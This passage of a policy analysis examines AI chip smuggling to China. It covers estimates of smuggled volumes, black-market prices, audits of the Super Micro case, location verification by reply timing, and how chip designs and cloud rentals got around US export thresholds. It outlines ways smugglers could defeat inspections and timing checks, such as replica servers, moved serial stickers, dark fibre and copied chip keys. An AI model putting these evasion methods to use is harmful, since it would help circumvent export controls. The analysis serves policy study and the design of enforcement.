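The weak point is the figure for average sales per dealer. The ranges for 2024 come from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Press reports implied that the average dealer sold about 200 chips a year, and Grunewald and Fist used this as the bottom of their range because some single orders ran to thousands. If the average dealer sold 200, the total for 2024 would be under 20,000. Reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, but the largest dealers may avoid reporters, so the average from press reports could be too high or too low.

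Dealers' sales can also exceed imports. A chip that passes through two dealers may be counted twice, and GamersNexus' field investigation *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops that salvage parts from broken boards of banned chips.

Epoch's resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. If the median is right, the 153,000 from the hand calculation would be 22% of the total, close to the assumed detection rate. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two models share some evidence, including five cases.

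To get its final figure, Epoch averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. This narrows the interval, because a low draw from one model is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. The final lower limit of 290,000 is therefore higher than the lower limit of either model. If the two models share errors because they rely on the same press reports, the true uncertainty is wider than the final interval.

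### Earlier and later estimates

In 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. In their 2025 paper, they estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from around 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Besides small dealers, they modelled a second route in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China. They assumed that one to ten companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverted 40% to 99% of them. They gave this route only a 20% chance of operating alongside the small dealers in 2024, but the allegations about Megaspeed have since made it look more important.

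Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies around 100,000 chips in total. They warn that some listings may be fake, and that larger deals probably never appear online.

In spring 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, bringing the total for both years to 452,000. Its median for 2025 had been 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment, so that one case raised it by 30%.

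| H100-equivalents, median and 90% interval | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch converted the CNAS chip count to get the CNAS figure in the table, allowing for the many A100s among the smuggled chips. ChinaTalk treated each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

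Much of the difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates comes from the types of chip they assume were smuggled. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of two thirds, but that their total computing capacity tripled because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch adapted the CNAS model of dealers. ChinaTalk did make one independent check. One of its analysts added up China's chips from all sources and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the other estimated how much capacity China's AI industry needs and got almost the same number. But smuggled chips are only 16% of that total, so the check could not rule out twice as much smuggling, which would raise the total to 3.3 million,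 well within the analysts' margin of error.

Trade records provide a better check. Juniewicz's September 2026 Epoch analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The goods are missing from the exporter's records, as one would expect if a Malaysian trader has to hide the destination and a Chinese buyer has nothing to hide. In the studies of Chinese tariffs, goods were missing from the importer's records because the importer was avoiding tax.

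At the average price in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route would account for more than a quarter of Epoch's median. The number would be smaller if Chinese customs recorded marked-up prices, or if some of the servers held unrestricted chips. Malaysia may also have recorded some of the shipments as exports to Hong Kong. Still, this evidence does not depend on a detection rate, and it makes the lowest estimates harder to believe. The shipments C4ADS documented, by contrast, amounted to about a thousandth of Epoch's median.

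Later writers have mostly repeated these numbers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, which is close to Epoch's chip count and probably comes from it.

### What restricted chips cost in China

Prices give some idea of how scarce the chips are, but not of how many arrived. Epoch lists three large orders of H100-class chips from reports in 2024: about 2,000 for $103 million, 2,400 for $120 million and 4,800 for $230 million, or about $50,000 a chip in each case. For two of the orders, Epoch also gives a lawful cost, about $25,000 a chip for one and $37,500 for the other, which implies mark-ups of 106% and 28%. Most of the difference between the mark-ups comes from the assumed lawful price.

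Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones at the time, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. In July 2025, a distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said "There's no shortage", according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

Prices in China rose steeply in 2026. A server with eight B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, cost almost $1 million in April and more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in June. The US price was about $400,000, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology report that attributes the rise mainly to American action against smuggling routes. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000,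 and that buyers were adapting gaming chips for AI work.

By late November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

| Date | Item | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100-class chip, large orders | About $50,000 | 1.3–2.1 | Epoch AI |
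| June 2026 | B300 server | About $1.1 million | 2.75 | 快科技 |
| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 | Ferreira |

The last figure is the highest asking price, and perhaps few buyers paid it. It implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000, well above the June figure. The two reports may describe different configurations, or US prices may have risen too.

Even the June price makes smuggling very attractive. With route costs of 10%, the break-even condition implies that smuggling would be profitable as long as the authorities stopped fewer than 60% of shipments. If smugglers compete and roughly break even, the higher price means they are losing many more shipments than in 2024 or paying much more for routes. If only a few smugglers can still get chips, they are making very large profits.

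The high prices may have causes other than enforcement. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply worldwide, and Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying some American chips. The A100 price is the most informative because an old chip should get cheaper. Buyers who pay three times as much for one presumably can't get enough newer chips.

Chips remain plentiful just outside China. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that after the US rule on remote access in November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. If B300 servers are hard to sell in Asia while Chinese buyers face prices several times higher, the border is a serious obstacle. But dealers in Shenzhen still had B300s for sale, so smugglers were getting some across.

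### Whether leaky controls still bind

Grunewald and Fist argued that smuggling probably undermined the controls significantly, and Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips provided a third of China's computing capacity strengthens that argument. Others point out that China is still short of chips. Even if Huawei, China's leading chip designer, had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, it would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

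These positions are compatible, and Grunewald and Fist hold both. The disagreement is over how much weight to give the smuggled share of China's supply, which is a poor measure of whether controls work. If China could lawfully obtain 2 million H100-equivalents and smuggled 500,000 more, the smuggled share would be 20%. If tighter rules then cut the lawful supply to 1 million and smuggling did not change, the share would rise to 33%, even though China's total had fallen by 40%.

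The smuggled share also depends on whether the total includes rented foreign machines. According to ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips make up 25% of the capacity inside China, and 16% when those machines are included. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half.

A better test would compare China's capacity with what it would have had without controls. Epoch notes that China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At the lawful prices in Epoch's two H100 cases, the same money would have bought 480,000 to 720,000 H100s. By that narrow calculation, the controls reduced China's capacity by 260,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and smuggling at Epoch's median more than made up for the loss. But Chinese companies would probably have spent far more if they could have bought the best chips, since the rest of the world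 was buying them as fast as Nvidia could make them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many more chips they would have bought, and the number could easily be larger than everything smuggled.

What the chips can be used for also depends on how they are distributed. Tavenner equates 450,000 chips with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If a few Chinese laboratories had them all in working clusters, they could train models on the scale of a leading American company. If hundreds of companies have 200 or 300 each, a typical order according to one dealer, the chips are useful mainly for running models and for smaller experiments. ChinaTalk doubts how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia does not service them. Procurement records and leaked contracts could show how concentrated the chips are. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook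 India, 2026) says researchers have reported finding signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, but a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would presumably show the same signs.

Quantities and prices over the same period would be the most useful evidence. If prices rise while deliveries fall, enforcement or some other limit on supply is working. If both rise, demand is growing and smugglers are keeping up with it. For 2024 and 2025 the evidence mostly favours the sceptics, since Epoch's estimate of smuggled capacity tripled while dealers reported no shortage. Prices in 2026 suggest a much tighter market, but none of the three groups has published an estimate of how many chips smugglers delivered that year. The 2026 licences for H200 sales provide another test, because lawful supply should lower the black-market price if scarcity keeps it high. Grunewald estimates that only about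 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under those licences, probably too few to have had much effect on the price.

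## Whether inspections and location checks can find diverted chips

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend on a guessed detection rate, and the guess is hard to improve because officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip is after it is sold. Sellers screen customers before a sale, and BIS visits some buyers afterwards. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived the company's compliance staff with false records and replica servers, then tried to deceive government inspectors. Some researchers and lawmakers now want chips to provide evidence of their location.

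### Screening and visits

BIS publishes a list of "red flags" for exporters, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs or equipment unsuited to the declared location. An exporter who sees one has to ask questions. Exporters are not allowed to protect themselves by avoiding the answers, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

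This duty weakens as the chips change hands, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Nvidia sells to server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many more small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. The resellers are liable too, but many are abroad and have little to lose.

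After a sale, BIS can carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are with the declared buyer. Inspectors need to know what should be there, but BIS's export filings and licence applications record what a buyer has received over time, not what it still holds. Most buyers do not have to keep inventory logs, though data centres with a special pre-approved status must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

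Funding for enforcement is also short. The federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, according to Burnham, an analyst who favours stricter enforcement, in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, spent about twenty times as much on servers in two years. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap.

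### The count of 2,107 servers

Super Micro set up a compliance programme during an earlier investigation into sales to Iran, which it settled in September 2006, according to Fortune (2026). As Company-1's orders grew, compliance staff held back shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

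EconoTimes reports that in August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the machines shown were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Some of the same replicas appeared again at a Commerce Department inspection in December. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes. A surveillance camera recorded the pair on 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. It is unclear whether the inspectors were deceived, but prosecutors had the recording when they charged the three men in March 2026.

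If the allegations are true, the August count showed only that a warehouse held 2,107 objects with the right shape and labels. Advance notice gave the organisers time to prepare, but a surprise visit might not have helped much, because the replicas were apparently available for months. To detect them, inspectors would have had to open some of the machines and switch them on.

The choice of auditor matters as much. Company-1 was a very large customer, so the people selling to it had a strong interest in its passing the audit, and one of them allegedly helped pick the auditor. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors, because the agency cannot do all the work itself. No such system exists yet. If the exporter or buyer could choose among accredited firms and pay them directly, some auditors might compete by being lenient. BIS could prevent this by assigning the auditors.

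A serial number on a sticker can't confirm the identity of the chip it is attached to. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using printed numbers for a first screening and then verifying a powered-on chip's identity with a secret key stored inside it. A replica would fail the second test however good its labels were.

Inspectors can also ask whether the buyer's story makes economic sense. At about $230,000 each, 2,107 servers would cost about $485 million. If each draws 10 kilowatts, which is typical for a server with eight advanced chips, running them would take around 20 megawatts. An ordinary warehouse doesn't have that much power, and a genuine cloud company has little reason to leave such expensive equipment in boxes for months.

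### Testing a sample

Testing every machine would take too long. If an inspector needs ten minutes to open, start and verify a server, 2,107 of them would take about 350 hours. A random sample is far quicker. If a fraction f of the servers is missing or fake, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the servers are missing, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of catching at least one, and testing them takes about five hours. If half are missing, a sample of five is enough. The inspector has to choose the sample from a complete list, because a buyer who can influence the choice will offer genuine servers.

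Avellar and Grunewald also propose random sampling that doesn't require a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and ask owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace some chips when they fail. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or roughly five. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica.

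A 48-hour deadline may be too long, since a direct flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler might get one chip back in time, though returning 29 at once would be much harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, ranks mail-in inspections below physical visits and electronic location checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections more favourably.

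| Check | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, replicas and moved labels |
| Live or fixed-camera video | Medium | Staged scenes and AI-generated video |
| Random return request | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers and chips flown back |

Inspections and location checks all start from what someone has declared. Nuclear inspectors learned the danger of this in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much broader range of information about each country. The equivalent for chips would be to compare inspection results with trade data, company records and dealers' advertisements.

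### How a reply time limits distance

Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to locate a chip because the signals often cannot get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Anyone can fake the signals with about $200 worth of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald also works. IAPS favours measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. This is much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but harder to fake.

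The check has four steps.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and records the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. It multiplies half that time by the fastest possible speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

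The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip, and the random number prevents anyone from sending back an old recording.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, which leaves at most 5 milliseconds for the signal to travel each way. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away if the signal went by fibre. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away by any route. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signing takes time and cables rarely run straight.

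If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, this result rules out China. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is about 1,900 kilometres away, and even at the speed of light a reply from there would take more than 12 milliseconds. In Hanoi the same reply would prove almost nothing, because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres from the city. To rule out China, a landmark there would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, and delays in ordinary network equipment could easily take that long. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining measurements from several landmarks and using other evidence where chips are close to a restricted country.

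A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is not in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is, because a reply after 60 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a building next to the landmark with a poor connection. The check therefore clears some chips and gives investigators a list of others to look into.

A fast reply also does not show who is using the chip. A server in Malaysia can pass the test while a barred company in China rents it. Servers in transit or storage cannot reply at all, so the check alone would not have exposed the replicas in August 2025. Company-1 could have said that it had not yet installed the machines. A deadline for the first reply after delivery would close this gap if someone followed up on every chip that missed it.

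American authorities have hidden trackers in some server shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). The trackers can cover part of a shipment's journey and may help to build prosecutions, but only for shipments that officials already suspect.

### Attacks on the method

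A smuggler can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes signals travel slower than light. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a verifier might decide from experience that a 10-millisecond reply means a distance of 700 kilometres. A smuggler using a private line over unused cable, known as dark fibre, could get the same reply time from a chip 1,000 kilometres away. A verifier can avoid this trick by always assuming the speed of light, which no signal can exceed, but it then has to allow for larger distances and place more landmarks near the countries of concern.

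Smugglers can also delay replies to hide where a chip is. This does not help them pass a strict test, but it makes a diverted chip look like the many legitimate chips with bad connections. A registry of intended locations helps, because a chip that used to reply in 3 milliseconds and now takes 50 needs an explanation.

The more serious attacks target the equipment. Someone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. An attacker can also copy a chip's secret key and use a computer beside the landmark to answer its challenges while the chip runs in China. How hard the key is to copy depends on how well the manufacturer protects it.

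IAPS judges that the method, combined with a registry, would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups other than states. The exception for states matters when the customers are in China, although most of the alleged smugglers so far have been brokers and small companies. CSET is more cautious, concluding that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

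### Hardware, cost and privacy

The H100 and later Nvidia chips can already prove their identity with a built-in key. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that Nvidia's documentation shows this. To add location checks, Nvidia would therefore need to change software, not redesign the chip. IAPS estimates that the software change would cost less than $1 million. Transformer also gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher total is only about the price of 54 AI servers.

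False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose the system covers a million chips and 1% of them miss a check each month because of faults, maintenance or bad connections. Officials would have 10,000 leads a month, nearly all of them innocent. Grouping chips by building would shorten the list, since a diverted shipment should make hundreds of neighbouring chips stop responding, or respond more slowly, at the same time.

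Chinese officials raised a different objection on 31 July 2025, when the country's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors, and it fears that foreign customers who distrust American chips will look for other suppliers.

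The timing check gives only a rough distance and does not expose the data that the chip is processing. But the worry about remote shutdown has some basis in the research, because IAPS discusses a possible later step in which regulators disable or slow chips whose location they cannot confirm, much as printers reject cartridges from the wrong region. Supporters of the American bill on location checks have tried to separate the checks from remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area. A later law could remove that clause, so foreign buyers still have to trust future American governments.

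### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that let customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia also confirmed that it was developing a location check based on communication delays with its own servers, due to appear first on its Blackwell chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

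The requirement may not reach the buyers who matter most, such as a dealer in Shenzhen or a property firm that orders chips through a reseller, because neither is a neocloud. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in finding that its customers are honest. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

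The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on exported advanced chips. The House Rules Committee's July *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic on-site audits, timing checks, or certificates from American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips. The last option would spare large American cloud companies much of the work, but it relies on Commerce testing their claims of control carefully.

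The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, unanimously according to Avellar and Grunewald. In June its House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered an amendment to a larger bill. The amendment begins with a government assessment of possible methods and a report to Congress. By mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. It was not yet law at the start of December.

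In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's main trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Still, Nvidia has since decided to impose its own tracking requirements on some customers, so it is hard to argue that the basic check is infeasible.

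A fairer criticism is that nobody appears to have published a field test of the method in 2026 with chips in ordinary commercial data centres. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100 chips with rented Google servers as landmarks, which suggests that existing data centres could supply many of the landmarks. A useful trial would include chips whose owners are trying to cheat, and would report how many honest owners' chips failed and how many cheaters' chips passed. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to prescribe one.

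### Malaysia's permit and rewards for informants

American inspectors need help from the countries that chips pass through. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Companies must give at least 30 days' notice. The rule makes it easier for Malaysian officers to act, because an undeclared shipment now breaks Malaysian law as well as American law.

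There is little evidence of the permit rule's effect. A smuggler who calls a server "computer parts" will not apply for a permit, so the rule works only if customs officers open boxes or someone tells them which ones to open. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records covers 2024 and 2025 together, so it cannot be used to tell whether smuggling fell after July. Comparing the gap month by month would be a sensible first test. American officials evidently remained worried, since the licence rule of November 2026 included Malaysia.

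Inspectors cannot open every box, so the government might pay people to report diverted chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US Senate bill introduced in April 2025, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports of export violations. The False Claims Act already rewards people who expose unpaid duties, but it depends on money being owed to the government, and diverting a chip usually creates no such debt.

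No such reward programme has operated for AI chips, so its effect is unknown. The Singapore fraud case began with an anonymous tip, so some people come forward without any prospect of payment. The size of a reward would depend on who broke the law. A penalty like the $252 million that BIS imposed on Applied Materials would produce a reward of $25 million to $76 million. An employee who reported a shell company with no assets would get nothing, unless the government paid rewards from fines collected in other cases.

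Rewards for informants may be well suited to chip smuggling because large schemes need many helpers. In the Super Micro case, people had to make thousands of replica servers and move them into a warehouse, and a logistics company repacked the real ones. Any of those workers could have given BIS more information than it got from the count of 2,107.

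## How chip buyers and sellers responded to each change in the rules

Inspectors look for chips that went somewhere the rules forbid, but Chinese companies also got a great deal of American computing power by buying chips the rules allowed or renting chips outside China. The US government has changed the rules several times since October 2022, and each time sellers and buyers adjusted to the new wording.

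Researchers can treat each rule change as a rough natural experiment and compare behaviour before and after it. The comparisons are imperfect because demand for AI chips kept growing and companies often acted before an expected rule arrived. Still, the order of events is clear enough to show which rules companies got around quickly.

### The A800 and H800

The US thresholds depend on total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed:

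TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Most AI chips work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so their TPP is roughly the same at either length.

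Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Transfer speed mattered because training a large model takes many chips that constantly share results. The A100 had a transfer speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both criteria, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing one feature. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, it confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in spring 2023. Both had the same TPP as the originals.

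| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
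| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Good engineers could partly make up for the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in late 2024, using software its staff had written to make the most of the links.

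These sales were lawful because a chip that did not meet the thresholds needed no licence for an ordinary commercial buyer in China, although sales to military users and blacklisted firms remained restricted. Export law has no close equivalent of the minor-alteration ruling that extended duties to Deacero's thinner steel rod. BIS cannot treat an H800 as an H100 just because customers use them the same way. It has to change the threshold or write to the seller to require a licence.

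### The H20

BIS changed the threshold in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could sell several small chips, each below the TPP limit, for the customer to join together. A data-centre chip now needed a licence for China if it had either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
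- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

For some weaker chips, the seller only had to notify BIS and give it a chance to object. These chips had either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The H800 was far over the new limits, and the A800 was slightly over them. Within weeks the press reported the specifications of a replacement, the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia therefore did not even have to notify BIS.

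Nvidia also made a version of its best gaming card that fell below the limit. The revised rule covered chips not meant for data centres only if their total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, and the RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia launched for China at the end of 2023, scored about 4,700.

These chips strongly support the third prediction, that products will appear just under a sharp threshold and move when it does. Nvidia adapted much faster than Deacero, which needed new equipment to roll thinner rod, whereas a chip designer can often disable part of an existing chip.

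Once BIS stopped counting link speed, Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second in the H20. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. How fast a chip runs a trained model often depends on how fast it can read its memory, so the H20 was useful for that work despite having only 15% of the H100's TPP.

In December 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not act against Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025, 16 months later. Epoch AI puts China's spending on H20s at almost $18 billion, which gives an idea of how much Nvidia gained from the delay.

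### Reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Including similar chips left Nvidia less room for another redesign. A letter like this binds only the company that receives it, but officials can send one without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 inventory and supplies that it could no longer use.

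The ban lasted about three months. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to issue them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter to October.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this in a January 2026 rule that offered case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, but the newer B200 has a TPP of about 40,000 and does not qualify. Nvidia did not need to redesign a chip this time, because officials had set the limits to fit one that already existed.

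The licences limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the text in the Federal Register. They also require the buyer to screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Washington takes 25% of H200 sales to China, a version of the taxed, legal trade that Becker and colleagues preferred to a ban. This approach has barely been tested because few H200s have reached China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that American conditions have complicated approvals and that Beijing is hesitant to buy H200s while its own chip industry is growing.

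### Renting chips outside China

Buyers also responded to the first rule in ways that needed no new product. According to *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, some companies had stockpiled chips when they heard rumours of the rule. Others bought through subsidiaries or turned to cloud services, which the rule did not specifically prohibit.

Renting chips remotely was lawful because BIS did not count it as an export. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A chip that stayed in Malaysia therefore did not count as an export to China, even if a customer in China was using it.

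Even blacklisted companies could rent chips. ForkLog's *Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing* reports that employees of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the US had sanctioned in 2019, told the Financial Times that it could not buy A100s but could rent them. They called this expensive but workable.

The American companies Google and Microsoft were among those offering Chinese customers the use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to Osawa and Holmes in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that the rules also did not stop Chinese firms from buying or renting chips for use inside the United States, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the firms interested.

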